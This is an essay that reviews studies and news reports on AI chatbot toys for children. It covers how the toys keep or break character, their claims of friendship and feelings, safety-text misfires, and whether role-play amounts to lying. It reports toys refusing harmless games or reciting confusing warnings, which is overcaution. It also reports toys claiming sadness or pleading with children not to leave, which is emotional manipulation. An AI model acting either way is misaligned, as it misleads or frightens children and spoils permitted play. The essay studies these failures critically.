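| The toy got a fact about the world or a book wrong | 7 | A toy denied that the caterpillar in a storybook ate on Thursday. | They corrected it in all 7 and tested it again in 6. |

Most children tried to correct the character by talking to it. One told a toy, "Your name is Will," and then asked for its name to see whether the correction had worked. Children checked in this way in 17 of the 58 episodes and gave up in 5. They went back to the settings only three times. In one case, a child had made a toy whose purpose was to be a fisherman, but the toy denied being one. The child rewrote the purpose, asked "What about now?", and rewrote it again when the answer was still wrong.

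The system's design may explain why corrections sometimes did not last. With every message, the software sent the model the toy's settings, the 12 most recent messages and a summary of the earlier ones. The model therefore always received a name from the settings, but once a name given in conversation was no longer in the recent messages, the model received it only if the summary included it. Children usually made their corrections in conversation, and the screen did not show that these were less likely to last. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such systems should show when they have saved a correction, and distinguish a character's lasting traits from details the model has improvised.

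These counts are a poor guide to how often a shop-bought toy would make these errors. The model was small, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models have stayed in character better in other tests. Some errors were also deliberate, because the second model altered facts for the lesson on AI mistakes. It ran on one day and only for toys whose settings were vague or inconsistent. The totals don't separate deliberate errors from spontaneous ones. Deliberate errors probably account for some of the seven factual mismatches and could have caused a few of the others.

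The logs also don't show what the children were thinking. A child who types "Your name is Will" might be fixing a mistake in a game, correcting a machine or reminding a friend. When a toy got the Thursday part of the caterpillar story wrong, one child told it "you're lying" and demanded the truth. The child may have meant this as an accusation, but children also say it to each other when they disagree about whether a goal counted.

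### A rocket with a birthday

Shop-bought toys give similar answers, and children who meet one for the first time ask much the same questions. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with three toys from the company Curio: Grem, the plush alien; Gabbo, a robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to the chatbot of the same name. The children belonged to a design group at the University of Washington and knew the adults who sat with them. Two sessions with eight children can't show how common any behaviour is, but this is one of the few studies to record what real products said to children.

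When a boy whom the researchers call Joon asked Grok when its birthday was, it said 28 August and proposed a "mini rocket party". Joon then wanted to know when its friends' birthdays were. Nobody needs to check the date, because it is a fact of the story, and it gave the children something to play with.

Grem's answer about swimming was more mixed. A girl called Ivy asked whether it liked swimming in the dump, and Grem replied that it couldn't swim but would love to swim at a beach if it could. (It also called her Nina, the name of another girl in the group.) Ivy was surprised: "You can't swim?" When Grem said that it couldn't draw either, a boy called Logan wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note. Both children seem to have taken these limits as facts, which they were. The beach was part of the story, and it didn't obscure the fact that Grem couldn't swim.

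The toy was less reliable when a child told it what it was. Elias said that he was in college and the toy was in pre-K, the school year before kindergarten. The toy suggested that they have some fun in pre-K, and at another point called itself "the 2K kid". Dangol and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise teasing. The inconsistency itself is trivial, because a stuffed rocket doesn't go to school. The readiness to agree is more worrying, because a toy that accepts whatever school year a child gives it might also accept that it is alive. In the summer workshop, though, one toy rejected a child's false claim that the caterpillar had eaten two pears on a Wednesday, even when the child repeated it.

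Elias also called the toy "fake", just after he told it that he was smarter than it was and it cheerfully agreed. He may have meant that it was only a machine, or that its agreement was insincere. The toy replied that it was a rocket with a "friendly face", which addressed neither meaning. Elias gave no sign of being misled, but a younger child who called the toy fake to find out whether it was would have learned nothing from that reply.

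Logan came closest to seeing the weakness of all such answers. He accused the toy of being evil and asked whether this was true, and the toy called itself fun. He then asked whether that was what an evil person would say. "You got me there," the toy replied. The same software produces a toy's account of itself whether or not the account is accurate, so asking the toy again is a poor way to check.

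### A changed story and a voice in another toy

In the same sessions, the children finished comics about things that might go wrong with an AI toy. Dangol and colleagues prepared seven comics, and each child completed at least three. In one, a child asks a toy to retell a story and the toy tells a different version. Ivy drew the child persisting until the toy told the right version, about a robot sailing across the Milky Way. In Joon's ending, the toy is thrown into the ocean, and he wrote "bad quality" and "Grok is overpriced" beside it.

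Neither child treated the second version as just another story, although people often change a tale when they retell it. The comic may have encouraged this, since it presented the change as a problem. Joon had also been annoyed with Grok, which he said "did not work" and "did not listen". Still, Ivy's ending resembles what most children did in the summer workshop, where they tried to get back the character they already knew.

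Another comic, which raised a harder question about identity, shows a toy that breaks and is repaired by a parent, after which its voice comes out of a different plush toy. Dangol and colleagues don't describe an ending by any child for this comic, so we don't know what children would make of it. The situation is plausible. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) for the consumer group PIRG, describes two plush toys, Curio's Grok and a teddy bear called Kumma, whose speakers sit in a zipped compartment.

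Suppose somebody moves Clover's speaker from a toy rabbit into a bear, and the bear says "I'm Clover". The persona, voice and stored conversations are the same, but the child may think of Clover as the rabbit she sleeps with. She can decide which toy is now Clover, because that is part of the story, but she can't decide whether the bear has a record of what she told the rabbit, because that is a fact about the device.

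The comics also show how a commercial message can sound like a character's own wish. In one, the toy has forgotten a child's school friends and asks for $4.99 a month to extend its memory. A girl called Sofia accepted the explanation but haggled with the toy over the price, as if the toy had set it.

### What toys told adults about their feelings

The toys made their boldest claims about friendship and feelings in tests where adults talked to them. Common Sense Media's own researchers spoke to Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, using accounts with stated ages from 6 to 13. Murray and colleagues bought four toys for PIRG. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, found no age setting on Kumma, and could not keep Robot MINI online long enough to test it.

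News coverage can obscure who was talking to the toys. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reported that toys agreed when "children" called them best friends, but Common Sense Media's transcripts label the speaker as a tester. An adult tester knows roughly what a worrying answer would be and can keep pushing until the toy gives one. Speech recognition software also processes an adult's voice more easily. Such tests show what a toy can say to an account in a child's name, but not how often children hear it or what they make of it.

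With that caution, some of the toys' answers claimed friendship, feelings and wishes. When a tester worried aloud about using Bondu too much, the stuffed dinosaur insisted "I'm real as your friend". The word "real" is ambiguous here, as it is when an adult asks a child whether Batman thinks Robin is real. Bondu is a real object, and a child may really think of it as a friend, but neither makes it a friend in the sense that another child could be. The robot Miko 3 told a tester that their chats "make me so happy". When the tester confessed to a crush, it said "Brushes, blushes, and hides", as if reading stage directions aloud, and when asked whether it ever wished it could hold the tester's hand, it said "I wish I could".

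Common Sense Media rated 27% of the toys' outputs as unsuitable for children, but that figure also covers subjects such as drugs and self-harm, so it doesn't measure how often the toys make false claims about feelings. When Klein asked the makers for comment, Curio said that using AI with children carries a heightened responsibility, and the makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not reply.

When PIRG's testers asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it said, "I would feel very sad," and added that the user meant a lot to it. This was the most direct statement about feelings they got. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media had a different complaint, telling CapRadio that an AI toy won't say that a child is hurting its feelings. Both observations can be true, since a toy may put up with any insult and still protest when the child wants to leave.

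Murray and colleagues stress that the toys' answers also varied from one session to the next. Grok sometimes said a cheerful goodbye and sometimes said "Bummer" and suggested another activity. When a tester asked to turn it off, it said that it loved spending time together but that the user could press its power button. That answer used the same voice for a claim about the relationship and a correct instruction for operating the device.

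Murray and colleagues don't record any toy's answer to the question "Are you alive?" The closest is Miko 3's reply when a tester asked whether God was real. It called this "a human thing" and said that a human could answer better, which implies that it isn't human. A child who understood this would have learned something true, but it wouldn't contradict the robot's claims of sadness, since most children think that dogs can be sad, and dogs aren't human either.

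Kumma came closest to saying what it was. By default it introduced itself as "your best AI friend", which combines a fact about the device with a claim about the relationship. A five-year-old probably knows the words "best" and "friend" but may not know what "AI" means.

Consumer groups have mainly looked for more obvious dangers. Daily Voice led its report on PIRG's 2026 tests with sexual answers and a $120 stuffed panda that gave testers a ten-point list of places to find knives. Parents need to know about such answers, but the public record now covers what toys say about danger more fully than what they say when a child asks whether they are alive.

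### Which contradictions leave a false belief

Contradictions between facts of the story are mostly harmless. If Clover, a plush rabbit, is five years old on Monday and seven on Tuesday, neither age was literally true, and the child can choose the one she prefers. The children in the summer workshop did roughly this when they told a toy its name again. Contradictions do disrupt the game, though, and more so when the toy forgets something the child made up herself, such as the name Stitch Hawaii McCauley.

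A very young child may believe that the burrow exists. If she does, the story gave her that false belief, not the contradiction. If Clover kept every detail consistent for a year, the burrow would only seem more real, much as Santa does when the biscuits disappear every Christmas.

Contradictions about the device are more serious, because the child may act on the wrong answer. The three toys that Murray and colleagues managed to test listen in different ways. Kumma records only while somebody presses its paw. Miko 3 starts recording when it hears its name and stops ten seconds after the user finishes speaking. Grok listens whenever it is on, and it surprised the testers by joining conversations that weren't addressed to it. A child can't work out from one toy how another behaves. If Clover tells a child on Monday that it hears only when she squeezes its paw and on Tuesday that it hears everything,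 at least one answer is false. If she believes a false answer, she may tell Clover a secret or talk about one nearby.

A character that claims to care about a child can mislead her when it forgets what she has said. A tester told Miko 3 that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked it what his favourite colour was. The robot couldn't tell him, because in its ordinary mode it kept nothing from one request to the next. An adult can put this down to the software. But if the same robot has told a child "You mean a lot to me", she has reason to expect it to remember such things, and might wrongly conclude that it forgot because it doesn't care about her.

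A character's most misleading statements need not contradict anything. Miko 3 could tell a child every day for a year that their chats make it happy and still pass any test of consistency. A toy's behaviour might even seem to confirm such claims. According to Common Sense Media, when a tester stopped answering Bondu, it sent several messages to win back her attention. In one of PIRG's tests, Miko 3 reacted to the question "Can I go now?" with a frightened expression and its hands on its face. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Klein that toys which talk and move may "seem more alive". A child who reasons from evidence would find plenty in this behaviour to suggest that the toy has feelings, much as the older preschoolers found evidence for the Candy Witch in the toy she left them.

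Some of these claims are demonstrably false, whether or not a machine could ever have feelings. Miko 3 told a tester that it looked forward to their chats, which implies that something goes on in it between chats. But a language model computes only when the software sends it text, so no part of it is waiting for the child. A promise to always be there can also be false. Common Sense Media found that some toys that present themselves as constant companions allow only 30 hours of free use a month.

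The same words can also be a fact of the story in one setting and a claim about the relationship in another. In the summer workshop, one child wanted a baby doll that would "play, cry, and be cute". If that doll cries, the child knows it is because they asked for a doll that cries. But no child wrote Miko 3's line about being sad, which it gave when asked what would happen if the user really left.

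A useful check is to ask what a child would do if she believed the statement was true outside the game. If she believes in Grok's birthday, she might draw it a card. If she believes Miko 3 will be sad without her, she might stay indoors when her friends are waiting. Even a child of nine or twelve could plausibly believe this, since most of the children who met the robot Robovie thought it had feelings after it protested about going into the closet.

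If Clover later adds that it is a computer program that doesn't run while the child is away, the child has heard both a true statement and a false one from the same rabbit. The true one is less friendly, and she can't tell from the voice which to believe.

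## When leaving the character misleads a child, and when staying in it does

When Clover mentions mid-story that it is a computer program, the child at least hears something true. Many of the persona breaks that researchers and journalists have recorded are less informative. In a University of Cambridge study, a five-year-old told a soft toy that she loved it, and it replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The toy dropped its playful character without explaining what had replaced it.

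Staying in character can also go wrong. In the same study, a three-year-old said "I'm sad", and the toy answered that it was a happy little bot and changed the subject.

### Fourteen children and a toy robot

The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the year-long project, which published its first findings in March 2026. The researchers surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, Curio's stuffed robot. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation.

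The team studied only fourteen children so that it could watch the play closely. A group that small can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often. Adults were also present, so the sessions reveal little about how a child alone in a bedroom would understand Gabbo. Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that the researchers found only seven earlier studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before large language models became widespread.

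Several children hugged or kissed Gabbo or said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Emily Goodacre, who co-led the study, stressed that this might just reflect vivid imaginations, though she also saw the potential for an unhealthy relationship. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a preprint that seems to describe the same sessions, reports that the children were curious about what the toy could perceive. Children kiss dolls too, so a child who kisses the toy may well be playing, but one who wants to know whether it can see her is more likely to be asking sincerely.

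### Six sources of a break

The table sorts persona breaks by cause. The last column is an inference from how children explain the behaviour of people and machines.

| Source | What happens | What a child could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Safety text | A filter or the model produces a warning or a refusal. | It is angry, or I did something bad. |
| Reversion to the assistant | The default assistant answers in the character's place. | Somebody else is in there now. |
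| Literal refusal of pretence | The model treats a move in a game as a factual matter. | It doesn't want to play with me. |
| Scripted reset or sales prompt | The toy plays a stock line or mentions a product. | It is bored, or it wants me to get something. |
| Mishearing | The speech software passes on the wrong words. | It is ill, or it doesn't care what I said. |
| Deliberate disclosure | The maker has the toy explain what it is. | It was lying before, or it has stopped liking me. |

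None of the studies discussed here measured these conclusions by asking children, after each kind of break, what they thought had happened. The closest evidence is from Dangol and colleagues, who recorded what eight children aged 6 to 11 said when Curio's toys failed. Children give human reasons, such as tiredness, for a chatbot's silence, but they may not explain a sentence about guidelines the same way.

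### Warnings written for somebody else

The girl who got that reply is called Charlotte in press reports. According to The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026), she had been chatting happily with Gabbo about her family and had offered it a couple of kisses. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, attributes the reply to a child-safety filter on OpenAI's language model. Nobody had given Charlotte any guidelines. The reply may have referred to the model's own instructions, which she could not see, but that is a guess.

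The Cambridge report criticised the reply for not using child-friendly language and not explaining why the subject was off limits. Jenny Gibson, who led the study with Goodacre, told Dezeen that guardrails are important but that this was perhaps a case of "overcompensation" (*AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*).

Charlotte could have concluded that saying "I love you" was naughty. Curio's toys make that conclusion easier to reach, because a child would get a kinder answer to an insult than to those words. When children in Dangol and colleagues' study called the toys ugly or dumb, the toys stayed friendly and often apologised.

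A little evidence suggests that Charlotte did not take the reply badly. Restin shows Charlotte's drawing of Gabbo dancing and says that she really liked the toy. She probably made the drawing in the interview, and if so, she still liked Gabbo after the warning. We don't know how she understood the warning, and she may have ignored a sentence full of words she didn't know.

Other safety texts are easier to understand and more upsetting. Spichak reports that a Miiloo toy, which runs on a Chinese language model, was asked why President Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. The toy called the remark "extremely inappropriate and disrespectful". A child who thought the toy was angry would have understood the words correctly and would be wrong only in thinking that anyone felt the anger.

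*AI Stuffy Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You' Completely Unprompted* (Gach, 2026) describes a BBC test, published in early November 2026, in which a reporter asked My Baby Bunny, a plush rabbit sold for children aged three and up, how babies are made. The rabbit gave short factual answers at first, then refused to give "explicit sexual details". When she asked what "sexual" meant, it replied with unrelated safety text: "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It told her to call the emergency services or go to the nearest adult or neighbour, and to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself.

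Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*, says that the toy appeared to mishear the question. If so, the toy broke character because the speech software supplied the wrong words and the model or a filter then responded suitably to them. A filter could also have reacted to the word "sexual" with the wrong script. The BBC could not find the manufacturer to ask.

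The reporter was an adult, and the rabbit apologised when she said she had not mentioned self-harm. A three-year-old would probably not know what to correct. She might even mistake the refusal for a threat, since "I can't help with killing you" sounds very like "I can't help killing you". An older child might believe she was in danger and go to a neighbour's house alone, as the rabbit had advised. These are inferences too, but they show how a message that could protect one child might frighten another.

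### Presents, bedtimes and tickling

Safety rules do not explain every break in the Cambridge sessions. When a three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, it said "I can't open the present" and changed the subject. Restin, who calls the girl Evie, reports that she also tried to put Gabbo to bed, and that it told her it never got tired and was always ready for more fun.

Breaking character can end a child's game without telling her anything useful. Gabbo was right that it couldn't open a present, since it has no working hands. But Evie had invented the present and presumably knew that nobody could open it except in pretence. She learned nothing about the toy that mattered to her game, and she lost the game. Grem's answer about swimming worked better because it admitted a real limit and still let the game continue.

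Gabbo's reply about bedtime is harder to classify. A toy does not get tired, and a child might be glad to know it. But Gabbo's statement that it doesn't sleep is confusing, because its maker, Curio, uses "sleep" to mean being off. Adults in Dangol and colleagues' study taught the children to switch Curio's toys off by saying "go to sleep". The reply also implied that Gabbo was eager for fun, a claim about its feelings that is no more literally true than a robot's bedtime.

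It is unclear why a model would refuse such a harmless game. Gabbo's software may have received only the words "here's a present", without the accompanying play signals. It may also have been instructed not to claim abilities it lacked, in which case the refusal would be a side effect of an attempt at honesty.

Older children can take such refusals as information. Elias, a child in Dangol and colleagues' study, tickled his toy's toes and remarked that it didn't react. The toy picked up the remark and replied that it could not be tickled. Later he said he wished it would laugh. He was disappointed with the product, but nothing he said suggests that he felt rejected. Nobody has tested whether a three-year-old would distinguish disappointment with a toy from rejection by it.

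### Resets, adverts and sudden Mandarin

Stock lines caused many breaks for the same eight children. When Nina asked Grem for a story and told it to continue, it went silent or started over with a line such as "What would you like to do today?" She shook it and asked, "Are you awake now?" This was a sincere question about the device, but the toy's next stock line did not answer it. Eventually she decided that "this thing does not work".

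Nina's conclusion was fair, and so was Joon and Malik's, who said the toy was "advertising" when it sent them to Curio's mobile app. These are the best records of what children conclude from a break in character, and they suggest that some children of this age explain it by the product rather than by the toy's feelings. However, these children had practice discussing technology with adults, and the five-year-old who went looking for Gremmy's charger simply did what the toy asked.

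The children did not always treat the toy as a product either. In Joon's comic the toy ends up in the ocean, which he called a "timeout", as if it had been naughty. But a child can know that a machine is faulty and still be cross with it, just as adults get angry at printers, so we can't tell from this remark what he believed about the toy's intentions.

In November 2026, NBC News found another kind of break. Some of the toys it tested switched from English to Mandarin without warning, according to *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026). The report does not give a cause. The speech software may have mistaken an English phrase for a Chinese one, or the model may have slipped into a language common in its training or instructions. Either way, a Mandarin speaker might not notice anything wrong, but a child who speaks only English suddenly cannot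 understand the character. She could decide that her toy is ill, talking to somebody else, or being silly on purpose.

Reversion to the assistant can be harder to notice, because the voice and language stay the same. After explaining conception to the BBC's reporter, My Baby Bunny offered to explain it "in a simple, kid-friendly way". An assistant might reasonably offer that to a parent, but coming from a toy rabbit sold for three-year-olds, it suggests that the model's instructions about its audience had stopped guiding its replies, or had never been clear.

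NBC's most alarming example may have a similar cause. The Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat advertised for "safe roleplay" from age three, described massacres and defined gang rape for the testers. The information seems to have been correct, and a general assistant might properly give it to an adult, but a cat that had stayed in character would have had no reason to know it.

The test is limited evidence about ordinary play. Few three-year-olds would ask about the Rohingya genocide, and although Tangermann first wrote that the cat described atrocities eagerly, he later wrote in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026) that testers could easily coax it into doing so. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to withdraw the cat, and by 2 December Amazon was removing most toys with AI chatbots from its site.

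### When the character carries on

When the boy said he was sad, Gabbo stayed fully in character and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The Cambridge researchers suggested that this may have signalled to him that his sadness was unimportant, though the boy did not say so himself.

Accounts of this exchange differ on whether the toy misheard the child. Restin presents the toy as having listened but responded badly. The university says that it misheard, and Dezeen explains that it took "I'm sad" for "you're sad". Gabbo's reply would have been a good response to "you're sad". Better instructions about comforting children would not have helped, because the words the model received contained no request for comfort. The toy needed more accurate speech recognition, or a way to check what it had heard before trying to cheer the child up.

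The boy could not have known any of this. He had told Gabbo something that mattered, and Gabbo suggested talking about something else. Goodacre worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and then get comfort from neither. The researchers observed play sessions but did not follow the children afterwards, so they could not test whether that happens over time.

A character can also carry on when a child wants to stop. Elias told his toy to go to bed, asked if it could do so for two seconds, and then said he just wanted it to go to sleep, but it kept offering him activities. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The software needed one exact phrase to stop, so it handled his sincere requests as more conversation.

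Some toys appeal to the child's sympathy. Klein reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn brought a Miko robot to a Senate hearing in January 2026 and objected that it tells children "please don't go!" and "take me with you". Klein's article does not give the conversations in which these lines occurred, and they would be harmless in a game about a robot stranded on the moon. But Miko 3 gave PIRG's testers sad and frightened reactions when they asked about leaving.

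A child who tells a toy a secret may be misled even if the toy answers kindly. In one of Dangol and colleagues' comics, a toy mentions a child's secret in front of the family. Elias drew himself confronting the toy and then throwing it away. Ivy thought it should apologise, and imagined leaving it alone in the playroom and telling it no more secrets. Both children treated the toy as a friend who had broken a confidence. The scenario was imaginary, so it shows what they expected of a confidant, not how Curio's toys behave.

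Real toys can pass on a child's secrets through written logs. Curio's app gave the researchers logs of what the children had said, and Common Sense Media found that Grem and Bondu both provide transcripts. If Clover accepts a secret as a loyal rabbit would, the child may reasonably think it stays with Clover. She would be wrong as soon as the toy logged it, even if nobody ever read the log.

The log might help a child in trouble, provided that an adult looks at it. In Common Sense Media's poll, a third of parents whose children used AI toys were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Those parents may not have been following the conversations closely enough to notice if their child disclosed bullying or abuse.

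### Staying or leaving

The same response can be right or wrong depending on whether the child is playing. This table gives one recorded exchange for each combination.

| | The child is playing | The child has a sincere need |
|---|---|---|
| The toy stays in character | During a pretend spaceship race, Gabbo began a countdown, Charlotte continued it and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" | A boy said he was sad, and Gabbo said that it was happy and changed the subject. |
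| The toy leaves the game | Evie offered an imaginary present, and Gabbo said that it couldn't open it. | A BBC tester asked Grem how to run away from home, and Grem steered the question towards adults. |

The successful countdown that Restin describes involved the same girl and the same toy as the exchange about guidelines. Gabbo could join in pretence when the game gave it an obvious next line. An imaginary present has no obvious next line, since almost any reply would do.

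The last cell is the least certain. Stan does not quote Grem's words, so Grem may have sent the tester to an adult while still sounding like a friendly alien. That would be enough for a child thinking of running away, because she needs help from a person. But a child who asks whether Grem is alive needs it to leave the character and tell her what it is.

These records contain almost no deliberate disclosure of that kind. When Gabbo calls itself a "happy little bot", it reveals that it is a machine, if the child knows the word "bot", but it also claims to be happy. Gibson told Dezeen that a toy should not affirm love and could instead say that it doesn't have feelings like the child's. She added that researchers would need to test this reply with families. A child who has heard weeks of affectionate talk might find it honest, or might think that the toy no longer liked her.

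Charlotte's "I love you" does not fit neatly into either column. She may have been playing, as Goodacre allows, or she may have meant it and hoped for an answer. A toy that cannot tell has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the child is sincere, n the harm of staying in character when she is, and g the harm of leaving the game when she is only playing. Leaving does less harm on average when

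p × n > (1 − p) × g, or p > g / (g + n)

Nobody has measured these harms, so the numbers here are only illustrative. If ignoring a sincere need is nine times as bad as spoiling a game, the toy should leave the character whenever the chance that the child is sincere is above one in ten, which means leaving often. This assumes that leaving does nothing worse to a playing child than spoil her game. If the toy leaves by reciting a crisis script, as My Baby Bunny did, it may frighten her as much as a missed need would hurt another child. The two harms are then equal (g = n), and the threshold rises to one in two.

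Leaving the character gently keeps g small. A child who was only pretending to run away loses very little if Grem suggests talking to a grown-up, and she can restart the game with her next sentence.

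## Whether playing a character for a child is a form of lying

Suppose a four-year-old girl has a plush fox that talks using a language model, and on four days of one week she asks it, "Are you real?" On Monday they are pretending to hide from hunters under the kitchen table. On Tuesday she is awake in the dark after a bad dream. On Wednesday a boy at nursery has told her that the fox is only a computer. On Thursday she is about to tell it something nobody else knows. If the fox gives the same false answer each time, that it is a real fox from the forest, few people would call Monday's answer a lie, but most would be uncomfortable with Thursday's.

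### Why a storyteller is not a liar

Drayson (2021), in *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, contrasts two remarks that have the same form. "Your cat is on my porch", said to a neighbour, is a factual claim and can be wrong. Someone who tells a niece "Your giraffe is on my spaceship" is playing, and it would be silly to object that the speaker owns no spaceship.

The philosopher John Searle explained the difference in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975). A person who asserts something takes on obligations, such as believing it and being able to back it up. A novelist who writes that it was raining in Dublin only pretends to assert it, and doesn't take on those obligations. Searle distinguished this from pretending that aims to deceive. A man who pretends to be President Nixon to get past the White House guards is trying to fool them, while a man who pretends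 to be Nixon in a game of charades isn't trying to fool anyone, even if both say the same words. For Searle, a text is fiction because of what its author intends and because conventions suspend the ordinary obligations.

On Monday the fox resembles the man playing charades, but it is unclear who is pretending. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) reviews why many theories of language deny that a chatbot's sentences mean anything. For instance, the software does not intend to communicate or choose to follow the conventions of a language. If that is right, the fox cannot assert anything, so it cannot lie, and it cannot pretend to assert anything either. This would clear the toy of lying on all four days, but not the company, whose staff chose the fox's character, wrote its instructions and decided to sell it for four-year-olds.

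In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Kendall Walton argues that something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. Props are objects that help determine what they should imagine. If children agree that the floor is lava, whether a child has burnt their feet depends on where the real carpet ends. A doll is a prop that represents itself, since the players imagine that this very doll is a baby. The theory does not require an author with intentions, so cracks in a rock that happened to spell out the start of a story about three bears could serve as a prop, and so could a language model's sentences.

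Eagle, in *Telling Tales*, also treats a storyteller's apparent assertions as a kind of make-believe, and notes that many of them can serve both as part of the fiction and as talk about it. Likewise, "I'm a real fox" adds to the story under the kitchen table, but on Wednesday, after the boy's remark, the girl may take it as a report on what the toy is.

### An audience that may not know

Both theories excuse false sentences only if the audience knows it is taking part in a game, or can at least find out. Voinea, Register and colleagues apply Walton's theory to chatbots in a 2026 article. They give his minimum condition for taking part, which is that a player must consider herself subject to the rules of the game. So if an impostor at the White House is playing charades, that doesn't make the guards players too.

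It is harder to say how strictly to read the condition. Mallory mentions that a viewer of the film *Fargo* might believe that it depicts true events. The film opens with a caption saying so, but the caption is part of the fiction. If fiction requires every member of the audience to know that it is fiction, the film-makers deceived that viewer. On a looser reading, it is enough that a work's intended audience could reasonably tell. Most adults can tell with a film, because they bought a ticket and can look up whether the events happened.

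Voinea and colleagues think that chatbots make it harder to tell fiction from reality than older kinds of fiction do. A novel has chapter headings and a video game has loading screens, but a chatbot often appears in the same sort of message window people use to write to friends. They call the result "leaky" fiction and list children among the users most likely to confuse it with reality. A plush fox is marked more clearly than a message window, since the seam down its back and its shop label show the girl that it isn't an animal, but they don't show her that its affection is part of a game.

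The condition therefore has to be tested one statement at a time. A four-year-old may know that her fox has never seen a forest, and play along when it describes one. She may have no idea whether it misses her at nursery, and believe it when it says it does. "Children know it's pretend" and "children can't tell" are both too general, because each is true of different statements in the same conversation.

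An adult who begins to doubt a story can look for evidence elsewhere, but a four-year-old mostly has to ask, and the obvious one to ask is the fox. If the fox stays in character when she really wants to know, she loses her easiest way of finding out that this is a game. That is a good reason to think pretending is acceptable only while the other player can step outside the game and get a true answer.

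### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two of the companies whose models can be used to play characters have written rules that follow much the same reasoning. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), it contains some hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with bioweapons. Anthropic treats honesty as nearly as firm, though it is not one of the hard constraints.

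Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements a speaker puts forward as true. Role-play that the user has set up does not count as lying. Anthropic calls statements made in it performative assertions, because both sides know that they do not directly express the speaker's own view. A company that builds a product on Claude may give it a persona with another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to a person who asks directly and sincerely. Anthropic also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements. This matters for a vague question such as "Are you real?", because a fox character could mislead a child by replying that it is a real friend, without denying that it is a computer.

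OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and ranks instructions in a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Developers may assign a persona. The rule against lying differs from most because a user may ask the model to lie to her, as people do in games, but a developer may not order it to lie to the user.

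With a talking fox, the toymaker is the developer and the child is the user. Both sets of rules therefore let the toymaker supply the character, but its instructions alone cannot turn a false answer to a sincere question into play. The child must also have joined in. Four-year-olds set up games constantly, so this requirement is not very demanding. On Monday the girl may have opened with "let's pretend you're a real fox", which is as clear a permission as any adult gives a chatbot, but she gave none on the other three days.

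Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wrote its rules with four-year-olds in mind. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults but recognises that Claude may still talk to children, for example through another company's product for younger users. Claude should adjust what it says if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but it should not assume a user's age from weak evidence. OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its rules for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the model should remind teenagers that it is not human and avoid immersive romantic role-play. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI developed the principles with the American Psychological Association, and that they put teenagers' safety first even where this may conflict with the chatbot's core functions.

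This girl would learn nothing from a reminder that the speaker is not human, since she knows that a fox isn't human. She would need to hear something closer to "not alive" or "can't feel". This matters because the models do reach toys, as PIRG researchers showed when they built a children's teddy bear on both companies' platforms. A written rule also doesn't prove that a model follows it, and OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully reflect the document.

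These rules depend on the word "sincere" or an equivalent. Anthropic and OpenAI leave the model to judge whether a question is part of the game. This is often easy with an adult who types in full sentences.

### The case that users understand the game

Mallory argues that most people who talk to chatbots are knowingly engaged in make-believe. The test case is ELIZA, a 1960s program whose best-known character, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's remarks into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

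Mallory suggests, more charitably, that the secretary was imagining rather than believing. He distinguishes the two by how they connect with the rest of what a person thinks and does. If she had believed that she had met a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have thought this momentous, and might have worried about switching it off at night. As far as anyone recorded, she did neither. She behaved more like somebody crying at a play who would rather not have a colleague watching. Mallory admits that he, unlike Weizenbaum, was not there, and that some people do get deluded.

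Tom Roberts makes a similar case about present-day chatbots. In the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, he notes that people confide in these characters for months but have few qualms about rebooting them or wiping their memories. It would be callous to treat a friend this way, though it is normal with a character in a book. Roberts also doubts that a chatbot is someone who can be wronged. According to the abstract printed in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he challenges those who credit chatbots with minds on the grounds that feeling and perceiving seem closely tied to having a living body.

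Adults often describe themselves this way. Voinea and colleagues quote a woman who had customised ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo: "I don't actually believe he's real". Another compared the experience to reading romance novels. People may say such things to a journalist to protect their dignity, but their statements fit the theory.

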